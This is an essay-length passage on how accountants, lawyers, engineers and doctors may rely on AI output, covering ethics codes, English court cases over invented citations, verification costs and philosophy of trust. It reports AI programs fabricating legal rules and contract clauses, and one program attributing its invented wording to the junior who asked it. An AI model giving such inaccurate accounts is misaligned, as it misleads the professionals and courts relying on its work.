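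The characteristics give the manager a better idea of what "appropriately tested" should mean. Going by the code's factor alone, she might run the system only once, on 500 leases with known answers. Non-determinism is a reason to run the same leases several times and see whether the entries change. Adaptivity is a reason to repeat the test later. The staff warn about "model drift", a decline in a model's predictive accuracy, and about updates that a supplier doesn't fully disclose, and she might not notice either. They also recommend assessing technologies in combination. If the lease system passes its entries to a second program that posts them to the accounts, a missed option could reach the balance sheet before anyone looks at it.

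Several of these characteristics also describe juniors. A junior cannot fully report how he reads a contract, may answer differently on a Friday afternoon, and changes his habits after feedback. This supports the parity view up to a point. But firms manage these failings through conversation and review, and a junior who gets through forty leases a day works slowly enough to allow for both. The system differs from him in speed and scale. A manager who discovers on Tuesday that the junior has misread a clause can stop him at lease 80, but a system running overnight will have finished all 1,000 leases before the manager can stop it.

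The staff also wrote that an accountant is expected to have or obtain "sufficient understanding of the technology" to judge whether its use is appropriate and whether she may rely on its outputs. This expectation is firmer than the code's factor, which is only something to consider. It still concerns the technology as a whole, so it does not turn Recommendation B into a rule about individual decisions. Buttery (2026), in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies*, reported the same expectation to Scottish chartered accountants and noted that these technologies often work very differently from older ones that followed fixed rules. IESBA expects its next technology publication to deal with AI specifically.

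The auditing board has taken a similar course, choosing guidance over new requirements partly because it could produce guidance faster, according to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). Grant Thornton Malta, an accounting firm, reported in *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) that more than 240 people took part in the board's discussions of technology, and that they considered the existing quality management standards a strong foundation but wanted practical help applying them to AI. IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes four guides, which cover common concepts, the firm's checks before deploying a tool, the tool's use on a particular audit, and monitoring afterwards. The board has published only the first and plans the others for 2027.

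This sequence suggests a sensible division of labour. The firm could test the lease system once for all its audits, which no single manager has the time or data to do. The manager would then answer the questions that only she can, such as whether this client's files are complete and whether its contracts resemble those in the firm's test. Firms don't divide the assessment of juniors in quite this way, because although they recruit and train them centrally, each manager still forms her own opinion of each junior.

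### Separate tests in medicine and tax

American law has a separate test for software that advises doctors, and its consequences are more serious than any in the accountants' code. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is ordinarily a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to make decisions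 about an individual patient.

The last condition resembles the strict reading of Recommendation B, since it concerns the basis of a recommendation rather than how the software works in general. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic or method, the data behind it and the evidence that it works. The guidance also takes account of time, since a doctor who must act within minutes is unlikely to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, however clearly the software presents it.

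Software that fails the condition can still be permitted, but it comes under device regulation, and its maker may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. The law therefore offers two grounds for relying on clinical software. Either the doctor can examine its basis herself, or the product is subject to a regulator that can demand evidence. The second ground is roughly what the philosopher Alex John London wanted when he gave tested accuracy priority over explanation. Accountants have no comparable regulator for lease software. The nearest equivalent in the code is a modest provision that an independent assessment of a technology's quality may affect how serious the accountant considers a threat to be.

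Applying the doctors' condition to the leases would help the manager with only some entries. When the system records a renewal option, it can point to the clause, and she can read it in a few seconds. When it records "no option", the basis is that it found no such clause, so it has nothing to show her. To review that entry independently, she would have to search the whole contract, which is the work she was trying to avoid, and a missed option is the error she fears most.

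Under the American Institute of CPAs' revised tax standards, which took effect in January 2024, members may rely on tools but not as a replacement for their professional judgment. In June 2026 the Internal Revenue Service's Office of Professional Responsibility went further in an alert on generative AI, which National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026) describes. The office applied the existing duties in Circular 230 to AI without writing new rules. Tax practitioners must understand how an AI system operates and develops content, along with its limitations and risks. They must also thoroughly review everything AI has written before it goes to a client or the IRS, and verify the facts, citations and calculations.

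The alert combines a technology test with a demand for review, and a practitioner who understands the system must still review its work just as thoroughly. Under the Circular, by contrast, a practitioner who takes reasonable care with human assistants is presumed to have been diligent. An adviser who uses the lease system to work out deductible rent would be unwise to assume that selecting and testing it carefully gives her similar protection. It is less clear whether verifying the calculations means checking all 1,000 entries or only the totals and a sample.

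### Work that nobody specified in advance

The separate test depends on a technology having a purpose, as a program that extracted dates from leases did. Suppose the manager instead gives a general-purpose system the leases, the board minutes and the client's correspondence, and asks it to find anything that looks wrong. It reads in the minutes that the company is closing a warehouse and suggests that the lease term in the accounts is too long. Nobody tested the system for this purpose, because the purpose did not exist until she typed the request. Nobody could say whether its use for the task is generally accepted, and the system itself chose which documents mattered.

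Critics argue that this looks much more like a junior's work than a calculator's. The manager would want to know whether the system followed her instructions, what it left unread and which doubts it should have raised with her. The supervision standards cover these questions, but the code's technology factors barely touch on them. In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, Peres Jorge (2026), a director at IESBA, conceded a related difficulty by asking what "sufficient understanding" means when most people in the market cannot understand AI. If hardly anyone can explain a general-purpose model, access to an expert does not help much.

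Defenders of the separate test reply that its factors include the nature of the activity and the extent of reliance so that an accountant can require more evidence where more is at stake. If the system's remark about the warehouse prompts the manager to read the minutes herself, she is hardly relying on it and needs little evidence that the system is good at such remarks. She would need much more if she were to change the reported debt based on the remark alone. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, similarly warns that the risks grow when accountants use AI at scale, at speed or with limited human oversight. A firm can also restrict a general-purpose system to approved tasks, each with a purpose that somebody can test.

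This answers the objection for suggestions that the manager can follow up. It works less well when the system reports that it found nothing wrong. If she does no further work because of that report, she is relying on it heavily, although it may not feel like reliance. She also cannot test the system in advance against every kind of problem the files might contain. Limiting the system to approved tasks solves this, but gives up much of what made a general-purpose system attractive.

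The reply also needs an account of how much understanding and testing each level of reliance requires, and IESBA has not provided one. Peres Jorge said that one of the questions the board "cannot answer alone" is whether what counts as sufficient understanding varies with the context and the degree of reliance. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* praises the code for resting on principles that need no rewriting for each new platform, which is an advantage when products change every few months. The drawback is that two conscientious managers could apply the same eight factors to the same system and reach opposite conclusions about the leases.

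The manager could still use both sets of factors, applying the technology factors to decide whether the system is fit to read leases at all and the supervision standards to decide how closely to review its output. She would rely mainly on the technology factors for recording payment dates, because the task is narrow and the firm can measure the errors. For the open-ended search, she would rely mainly on supervision, and would have to keep looking for problems herself even when the system reported none.

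## The case for checking every output

The lease manager can go through every factor in the code, for people and for technology, and still not know whether the entry for lease 412 is right. Advocates of the strict view conclude that she may use the AI system but may not rely on it. She can let it read the contracts, propose entries and point to clauses, but somebody has to compare each entry that matters with the contract before the entry goes into the accounts. She may use test results and past performance to decide which entries to check first, but not as a reason to skip the comparison.

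A language model that cannot find a renewal clause sometimes invents one, with a clause number and in the style of the other contracts, which a junior would hardly ever do. The invented clause looks just like a real one, so the manager cannot tell from the output which entries need checking. When she signs, she also vouches for the figures themselves, and a lender who relied on a wrong one will not care that the system is usually right.

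### Three English decisions

English judges have come closest to adopting this view, in cases about invented legal authorities. The leading one is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which considered two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to house someone while it reviews its decision, when the Act only permits it to.

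The law centre that instructed the barrister never checked the cases barristers cited, because it had not occurred to the solicitor in charge or his paralegal that any of them might not exist. That was perhaps understandable until the council's lawyer wrote that he could not find the five cases, and later that they did not exist. The paralegal asked the barrister for copies several times and received none. The barrister drafted a reply that treated the errors as cosmetic, and the solicitor approved it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". The High Court referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority over that response, and over the steps he had taken to make sure the barrister was competent for the work. It found no fault with the paralegal, who had passed everything to her supervisor.

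Nobody established where the five cases came from. The barrister denied using AI for her research, and the judges thought that either she had deliberately cited fake cases or her denial was untrue. They referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because they had questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. She said that nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her training, and her chambers disputed her account of how it had supervised her.

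In the other case, a solicitor pursuing an £89.4 million claim relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI tools among other sources. Eighteen of the forty-five citations were to cases that do not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the argument or contain the words quoted from them. One invented decision bore the name of the judge deciding the application.

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) also covers two cases, both from immigration law. In the one about supervision, a solicitor's name appeared on a claim whose grounds cited four authorities that either could not be found under the references given or were irrelevant to the point. He said that a part-time trainee had written the grounds and not verified the references. The tribunal could not understand why he had given the trainee this work, or why he had not checked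 the grounds before filing them. He told the judges that his staff had no way to use AI, although anyone with access to Google can use it. His spreadsheet of who had worked on which case had no entry for this one, so he could not say how many other files might contain similar errors.

The judges said the case was mainly about supervision. Whether the errors came from a trainee or from ChatGPT was "neither here nor there", because the solicitor had to make sure someone checked the document. They thought a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop.

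The fullest record of a failure comes from the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), because the law firm Pinsent Masons gave the judge 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with the firm's AI program. The firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement and release him from liability for them. When the judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator, the junior asked the program, which produced the text of a rule 12.37(5) that gave the judge this power. The real rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply. The program's answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website.

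The junior sent the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed the junior had found one. A partner read the draft letter to the court and replied, about an hour after receiving it, that it looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. Meanwhile, the junior asked the program for the exact wording again and was again told to check it. The junior removed the quotation marks, changed nothing else and sent the letter nine minutes after the program's last reply. It appears that none of the three lawyers had opened the rule.

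The judge did, and asked for an explanation. The junior used the same program to draft a second letter, which presented the invented text as a summary of several real rules. The senior associate approved that letter too. The judge found both letters misleading, though he accepted that neither supervisor had intended to mislead him.

The exchanges support the strict view particularly well because asking the program about its own quotation did not verify it. One of the program's answers even attributed the invented wording to the junior. When the junior later pasted in the full text of the real rule, the program correctly replied that the quoted words did not appear in it. The judges in *Ayinde* had already rejected a suggestion that lawyers could materially reduce the risk by telling a tool not to answer when it is unsure. In the High Court's view, the critical safeguard is to check any output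 against an authoritative source.

### Whether the courts asked more than they would for a junior

The High Court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against official databases, law reports or the databases of reputable publishers, and that this duty is no different from that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee. In *Cork*, the judge accepted that the supervisors did not know about the AI and might have expected a qualified solicitor to present words as a quotation only after finding them in a proper source. He still held that both supervisors should have checked. Someone who argues that AI and human work should be held to the same standard can therefore cite all three decisions in support.

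But the standard the judges describe for a junior's work is high. Probably few supervisors used to look up every authority cited by a colleague they trusted. The law centre did not, but its staff must now check all citations from any barrister, whether or not the barrister used AI. AI seems to have led the courts to enforce the duty to check people's work, which busy firms had partly neglected.

The judges added a few duties specific to AI. In *Cork*, the High Court thought the supervisors should have made clear that the junior must check every reference the program gave and tell them whether AI had been used. The Upper Tribunal expects supervisors to warn staff about using non-specialist AI for research. It also welcomed the use of specialist legal software by properly trained professionals, and demanded "rigorous checks" only for non-specialist tools. This is a problem for the strict view,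 because it suggests that a better tool may need less checking.

All three decisions concern statements of law that lawyers made to a court, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. In *Cork*, there was no opponent who might have noticed the error. Menzies (2026) drew the lesson for Scottish chartered accountants in *AI in practice* that technology does not reduce a professional's responsibility for accuracy. The lease manager can accept that and still not know whether she must check thirty entries or all 1,000.

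### An engineer's report and an engineer's drawings

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an opinion from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, concerns an environmental engineer who checked two pieces of AI work very differently. The engineer had to write a report on a contaminant and design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had just retired. The engineer used AI for a first draft of the report and for preliminary plans and specifications. The software was new to the market and to the engineer.

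The engineer compared key facts in the report with journal articles and searched for its phrases online to make sure they were not copied. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, but the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board approved of how the engineer had checked the report, and compared the check to the review an intern's draft would have received. It still found the report partly unethical, because the engineer had uploaded the client's information to an open tool without permission and had left out technical citations. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had sealed them without keeping "responsible charge", which means taking part in the work from conception to completion and making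 the engineering decisions or directing the people who make them. Under the society's definition, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings is not in responsible charge.

The engineer was competent at both tasks and did them in much the same way, largely by feeding the client's information to the software and revising what came out. The main difference was that the engineer compared the report with outside sources but only looked over the plans. The stakes also differed, because an omitted safety feature can injure people.

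The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". The phrase "at least" is compatible with the strict view but doesn't require it. The requirement of responsible charge is in one way stricter than that view, because an engineer could check every dimension afterwards and still fail to meet it.

### What full checking costs

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, accepted that lawyers must check AI output and asked how much benefit remains once they do. He argued that AI models have no connection to reality and are not transparent, while lawyers owe duties of honesty and must not mislead the court. He concluded that the more efficient AI makes lawyers, the more they need to verify its output by hand, and that the net value to them is often negligible. A podcast interview with him,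 Future Ready Lawyer's *The Verification-Value Paradox*, defines net value as the time saved minus the effort of verifying the work.

How much time AI saves after its work is checked depends heavily on the task. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawyer would need six hours to research and write a memo citing twenty authorities, and AI produces one in twenty minutes. She then spends twelve minutes on each authority, finding it and reading enough to see whether it supports the point, and another hour and a half searching for cases against her client that the memo may have left out. AI has saved her ten minutes. If it instead drafts a letter explaining to a client a deal she negotiated herself, she can check the draft mostly from memory and the file.

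| | Research memo | First draft of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to produce it with AI | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time saved before checking | 5 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Time spent checking | 5 hours 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Net saving | 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

A faster model would hardly improve the memo's result, because even an instant draft would save only another twenty minutes. The contrast with the letter fits the summary in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), which says verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. But the effort also depends on what the lawyer already knows. The letter is easy to check because the lawyer knows what it should contain, and it would still be fairly easy to check if the deal were worth ten times as much.

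*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify juniors' memos and expert reports, that Yuvaraj offers no data on how long checking takes, and that he relies on dated studies of older tools. A commenter with more than thirty years in practice replied that a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a nonexistent case and must also look for what the AI left out.

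The critique's point about juniors changes the arithmetic. The table assumes that the lawyer would otherwise do the research herself. If a junior would spend the six hours instead, and she must spend the same five and a half hours checking his memo, the checking time is the same either way and AI saves nearly all of his time. If she would normally check only five of his authorities, which takes an hour, then fully checking the AI memo takes her an extra four and a half hours and saves five hours and forty minutes of his. With her time worth twice as much as his, the firm loses by using AI. The paradox is therefore strongest when a firm checks everything from AI and only some of what juniors write. If the judges in *Ayinde* and *Cork* meant what they wrote about trainees, the difference in checking should shrink, at least for work that goes to court.

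Checking the leases for renewal options the system missed would take longer than checking the ones it found. Suppose the system records an option in 600 leases and none in 400. The manager would need perhaps a minute to read each recorded clause, or ten hours in all. Searching the other 400 leases, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours. She would still have to check the dates and payments.

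A reviewer could check only part of the work, but finding no errors in that part may prove very little about the whole. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, modelled how much confidence in a whole AI-generated document a reviewer gains when the claims she checks turn out to be right. They found that a fixed amount of checking provides weaker evidence as the document gets longer, and that this evidence is especially fragile when errors are sparse. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain one false claim or none, and a reviewer checks ten claims at random and finds nothing wrong. If the document makes 20 claims, the chance that it is free of errors rises from 50% to 67%. If it makes 200, the chance rises only to 51%. If the faulty version contained ten false claims among the 200, the same check would raise the chance to about 63%. A better system makes fewer errors,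 so a small sample is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### What supervisors do with a competent junior's work

Nobody rechecks all of a competent junior's work. If supervisors did, firms would gain little by employing juniors. The SRA's acceptance of small samples for routine work and the presumption of diligence in Circular 230 both reflect this. Even the critique in Slaw begins by claiming that lawyers verify everything but later criticizes many litigators for not reading the cases they cite.

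Strict advocates can answer that a supervisor who samples a junior's work also relies on what else she knows about him. This is a good reason to demand other evidence about the system before sampling its work, but a weaker reason to refuse such evidence once it exists. Suppose the firm has tested the system on thousands of payment dates from similar leases and found one error. Under the strict view, the manager must still compare all 1,000 dates with the contracts, which leaves her less time to check the renewal options, where errors are more likely and larger. The strict view also assumes that a reviewer will still notice a mismatch at the seven-hundredth entry, which experiments can test.

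The case for checking every output is stronger for legal citations, because a brief may cite only thirty authorities, few enough to check individually, and a single fabricated citation can ruin the client's case and the lawyer's reputation.

### When refusing the tool is the mistake

Strict checking may also lead professionals to avoid useful tools. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, said that refusing a proven tool can itself be negligent. The strict view allows the manager to use the lease system, but if she must check so much that it saves no time, her firm will probably go back to the junior, even if he misses more renewal options than the system would.

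She can avoid some of this by using the system to check the junior. He reads all 1,000 leases, the system reads them independently overnight, and she opens the lease wherever they disagree. If he misses thirty options, the system misses ten different ones, and neither reports an option that doesn't exist, she has forty leases to open, which takes less than seven hours at ten minutes each. No entry in the accounts then depends on the system alone, and she finds thirty errors she would otherwise have signed off on. The firm still pays for the junior's five weeks, and she won't find any option that both of them missed.

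### Checking a source and checking a judgment

A rule to check everything at its source works only where there is a source. The Upper Tribunal now separates some of the steps in checking legal citations by requiring a lawyer who brings a judicial review claim there to sign a statement that each authority exists, can be found with the reference given, and supports the proposition for which it is cited. Confirming that a case exists is clerical work, but deciding whether it supports the proposition means reading it and understanding the argument. A check for existence alone would have caught the five invented cases in *Ayinde* but not the misreading of the Housing Act, which is a real statute.

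A lawyer could truthfully sign the statement and still have a poor argument. Every case she cites could be real and relevant while a stronger argument goes unmentioned, and no database lists the argument she should have chosen. Engineers face the same limit. They can check a plan's dimensions and safety features against the site and the regulations, but they can't check the choice of approach that way.

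In the lease review, payment dates and renewal clauses are stated in the leases, but whether the company is reasonably certain to renew its lease on a shop is a judgment about rents, refits and the company's plans. The manager can verify the facts behind the system's answer, such as the cost of the refit, but no document contains the answer itself. If she accepts the system's conclusion because its reasons seem sensible, she is relying on it, however carefully she checked the facts. She can avoid relying on it by making the judgment herself, ideally before she sees what the system concluded.

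## The case that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Suppose the lease manager leaves some entries unchecked, and a missed renewal option turns up a year later. If the junior missed it, she can ask him what happened, and she may feel that he let her down. If the system missed it, she can complain to the vendor, but it would be silly to feel betrayed by the software. Some philosophers think these reactions reflect a difference between trusting someone and relying on something, and conclude that she can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

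### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrated the difference between reliance and trust with two examples. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month. He plans to burgle her house next Monday and relies on her to keep to her routine. He has good evidence that she will and a lot at stake, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, relies on Dr Smith, who has treated him for fifteen years, to relieve his pain when it gets worse, and it is natural to say that he trusts Dr Smith.

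Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from reliance. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone means relying on their good will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits, not his good will. Baier accepted that trust is often mixed with other kinds of reliance. For example, a customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

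Russell Hardin held that trusting someone requires believing that they take your interests into account because they are yours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, he thought people do this because they want a relationship to continue. The junior might look after the manager's interests because he hopes to work for her again. *Trust* objects that an employer might treat the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He has a reason to serve many of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew what it was.

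Other accounts concern what a person ought to do. Hatherley takes one from Nickel and Vaesen, in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, and trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust means relying on someone to meet a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, a friend who eats the leftovers is only relying on her poor judgment of quantities. If the two have planned to share lunch, he can trust her to bring it and expect an apology if she forgets.

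Hawley's account probably fits professional work best. Critics of Baier have pointed out that people trust strangers without assuming any good will, and the manager doesn't need an opinion about whether the junior likes her. The junior accepted the assignment and belongs to an institute with rules, so he has made a commitment that he can break.

Supervision reduces the room for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him. A manager who checks every entry in a junior's spreadsheet is not trusting him to get them right. If she leaves some unread, she trusts him with those. She also trusts him to tell her about doubts that she would never discover from the spreadsheet.

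### The argument against trusting medical AI

Hatherley used these accounts to argue that patients lose something when medicine comes to depend on AI. His argument has six steps:

1. Trust takes more than confidence that someone will perform well. The person must also have the right kind of motive, or be able to bear an obligation.
2. AI systems have no motives at all, so they have no good will and no concern for anyone's interests.
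3. Only something that people can sensibly blame for a failure can bear an obligation. If an AI system's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people will blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital.
4. AI systems can therefore be reliable, but they are not proper objects of trust.
5. If AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend more on the systems and less on the doctors' judgment.
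6. Patients' relationships with those who treat them will then contain less trust.

Someone could reject the first step by adopting a "risk-assessment" view, on which trusting someone just means judging that relying on them is low-risk. A well-tested system would then qualify for trust, but Stan would also count as trusting Jane, which is a strange use of the word. The manager could still sign the accounts under either definition of trust.

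The second step is harder to accept for systems that pursue a goal through many steps than it was for the typical medical system of 2020, which labelled images. Whether goal-pursuing systems have motives is open to dispute, and the philosopher Karen Jones allowed in 1996 that people could trust artificial agents as well as natural ones. Hardin, however, wrote that he would not, in the usual sense, trust a programmed automaton even if it tried to serve his interests. A critic might ask why the programming matters, since the junior also did not choose the upbringing that made him careful.

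The third step matters more for professional purposes and is harder to dispute. After an error, the junior can apologise, resolve to do better or lose his licence. A vendor can retrain a model, which may prevent the next error but does not hold the model to account.

The fifth and sixth steps are the weakest. Hatherley accepts that if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, patients would go on trusting the doctor who interpreted its results. He thinks this changes once the system is better than the doctor. But a doctor who defers to a more accurate system because she wants her patient to recover shows the kind of good will that Baier described. The patient can trust her to choose the system carefully, to notice when his case is unusual and to answer for the decision. He loses that trust only if she stops doing these things, or if he cannot tell who is responsible.

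### Trusting the people behind the system

In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), Hatherley replied to three sets of critics. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had objected that testing AI against trust between people begs the question. They proposed "simple trust", in which a doctor relies on a system without seeking more information about what it can do. Hatherley answered that, by this definition, Stan would start trusting Jane as soon as he stopped watching her house. He seems right about what the word "trust" means. Still, simple trust is close to the state that the technologists asked about in 2022, and naming that state does not settle when it is reasonable to be in it.

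Paul Faulkner's "predictive trust" is similarly thin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it consists of relying on someone to do something and believing that they will, so if they fail, the person relying on them can be disappointed but not betrayed. Faulkner considered it a genuine kind of trust, and distinguished it from "affective trust", which includes the expectation that the other person ought to be dependable. The manager could argue that predictive trust is all she needs from anyone who copies out payment dates. It is less adequate where she depends on the junior to speak up about something she did not foresee, because her prediction that he will do so rests partly on his knowing that he ought to.

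Starke and colleagues pointed out that people already talk of trusting bridges, cars and local governments. Hatherley replied that people also often say "jealous" when they mean "envious", which does not make the two the same. Starke and colleagues also suggested that trust in a medical system may really be trust in the people who develop and regulate it. Philip Nickel developed the related idea of "discretionary trust", in which a doctor gives a system discretion over a task and expects both that it will do the task well and that it ought to. In his account, developers who invite this expectation take on a moral duty to meet it.

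Hatherley answered the first suggestion by arguing that motives do not pass from people into the things they make. A table does not wish to impress anyone just because a carpenter built it to impress his family. Hatherley replied to Nickel that people also think a pencil sharpener ought to sharpen pencils, and that discretionary trust is only trust in the developers.

Nickel and Starke could concede most of this without weakening their position much. The manager needs somebody to answer for a failure, and it makes little difference whether she says she trusts the system or its vendor, as long as she knows which people she means. On Jones's account, she can even trust a firm, though it is harder to say whether she has grounds to trust this one. On Hawley's account, she should ask what the vendor has committed itself to. If the vendor accepts no responsibility in its contract for the accuracy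 of any entry, it has made no commitment to her about the entries, and she can only rely on them.

Hatherley also cites Mark Ryan's argument that calling AI trustworthy raises the system's status and disclaims the responsibility of the people who develop and use it. A file note that reads "we trusted the system" doesn't identify who decided to use it. The manager would do better to record that she relied on a particular version for payment dates, who approved it for that task, and who reviewed the results.

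### What can replace a colleague's accountability

These arguments help the manager see what she gets from the junior besides his entries, though not how many entries to read. Because he must answer for his work, he has a reason to take care and to admit what he does not know. He has to respond when she questions him, and he can be sanctioned for carelessness. A firm that uses AI has to get these things elsewhere, and the table compares four possible sources.

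| What the junior's accountability provides | Vendor's warranty | Insurance | Outside audit of the system | Named responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motive to take care | For the vendor, up to the amount it would have to pay | For the firm, if a bad record raises its premium | For the vendor, if failing would cost it customers | For that person |
| Admission of ignorance | No | No | Partly, by testing whether the system flags doubtful entries | Only of doubts she has herself |
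| Answers to questions | Only if the vendor also promises support | No | About the version the auditor tested | Yes, if she has read the lease |
| Someone to bear sanctions | The vendor, in money | No; the insurer covers the loss | No, except for the auditor's own mistakes | Yes, including loss of a licence |

The lower a warranty's liability limit, the less care it encourages from the vendor. Suppose missed renewal options cost the audit firm £2 million in claims, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to its annual fee of £40,000. The vendor then bears 2% of the loss and has far less reason than the firm to prevent it.

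An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that people who behave well only because of contracts and penalties are reliable but not trustworthy. A vendor that tests its product only for fear of paying damages has still tested it, so the manager might not mind. But such a vendor also has a reason to keep quiet about errors that nobody is likely to trace, so penalties are a poor replacement for the junior's readiness to admit a mistake unless the contract also requires the vendor to report known faults and gives someone the right to inspect its records.

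Insurance gives less reason to rely on someone, because it doesn't make them more reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without undermining the parent's trust. The extra insurance doesn't make the teenager a better driver, though. Similarly, a generous policy lets a firm compensate a lender who relied on wrong figures, but it doesn't make the figures correct.

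An outside auditor can check far more leases than the manager could and test whether the system's errors fall among the entries it marked as doubtful. If they do, the marks partly replace the junior's admissions of ignorance, but not the answer he gives when the manager asks him about lease 412.

Only a named person can supply something under all four headings, which may be why the professions keep insisting on one. But naming someone does not guarantee care, since the three lawyers in *Cork* were all answerable for their work and still let an invented rule through. A manager who signs for 1,000 entries overnight may be in a worse position, because readers can blame her for an error she had no real chance to prevent. Her accountability protects readers only if the firm gives her time, access to the contracts and the authority to reject the system's work.

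### How clients judge experts who use AI

Clients see little of these arrangements and have to judge the expert by what they can see. To study this, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people recruited online to imagine they were having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Each watched one of six versions of a video. The technician either checked his work against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or worked while an AI system monitored him automatically. He made two errors in half of the versions, correcting both, and none in the other half. He always completed the scan, and the AI was never wrong.

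On a seven-point scale, participants rated the technician's expertise at 4.61 on average when he used the book, 4.99 when he asked the AI and 5.71 when the AI monitored him automatically. The last rating was significantly higher than the other two, and the difference between those two could easily be chance. The researchers compared these results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advisers, where the three arrangements made no detectable difference to perceived expertise. They also cite an older study by Shaffer and colleagues, which found that patients thought less of doctors who used computerised diagnostic support.

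In the two studies combined, errors lowered every rating of the human expert, including benevolence, even though someone or something always caught the error. Kim and colleagues detected no corresponding change in trust in the AI, but they did not test whether the effect was larger for the human than for the AI.

In the medical study, the way the technician used AI changed how competent he seemed, but it had no detectable effect on ratings of his integrity or benevolence, which are closer to what Baier meant by trust. The higher competence ratings did not reflect better work, since he made the same errors, or none, under all three arrangements. A firm could therefore impress its clients by making automatic checks visible without improving its work. One participant suggested that the AI could alert the technician through his screen, so he could present the correction as a routine check. Kim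 and colleagues saw this as a possible design, but said their suggestions do not justify concealing AI involvement that matters to a patient's decision.

The participants were not real patients, and they judged a technician they had watched for a few minutes. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment also cannot show whom clients blame when an expert passes on an AI's error, which is what the lease manager has most reason to worry about.

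## The case for autonomy earned task by task

The person the firm names to answer for the lease review still has to decide how many of the 1,000 entries to read. Advocates of entrustment would have her count the system's errors on each task separately, and check a task less once errors on it became rare enough. Neither clear explanations nor the vendor's good reputation would justify checking less.

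This works only if "rare enough" is defined as a specific number. The practice comes from hospitals, which have long let trainees act alone, but hospitals do not provide that number.

### How hospitals let trainees act alone

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced the "entrustable professional activity" in 2005. It is a piece of work, such as leading a ward round, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is good enough at it. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes these activities, which describe work, from competencies, which describe a person. The accountants' code focuses mostly on the person, with questions about reputation and expertise.

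*Simulation training for emergency skills* lists ten Cate's five levels of supervision. The table pairs each with a possible equivalent for the lease system.

| Level | Trainee doctor | AI system reading leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but does not act | Reads last year's leases as a trial, and nobody uses the entries |
| 2 | Acts under direct, proactive supervision | A person compares every entry with the contract before using it |
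| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available on request | Its entries go into the accounts, except those it refers to the manager |
| 4 | Acts with supervision at a distance or afterwards | The manager checks a sample later |
| 5 | Supervises more junior colleagues | Checks the entries of juniors or of other programs |

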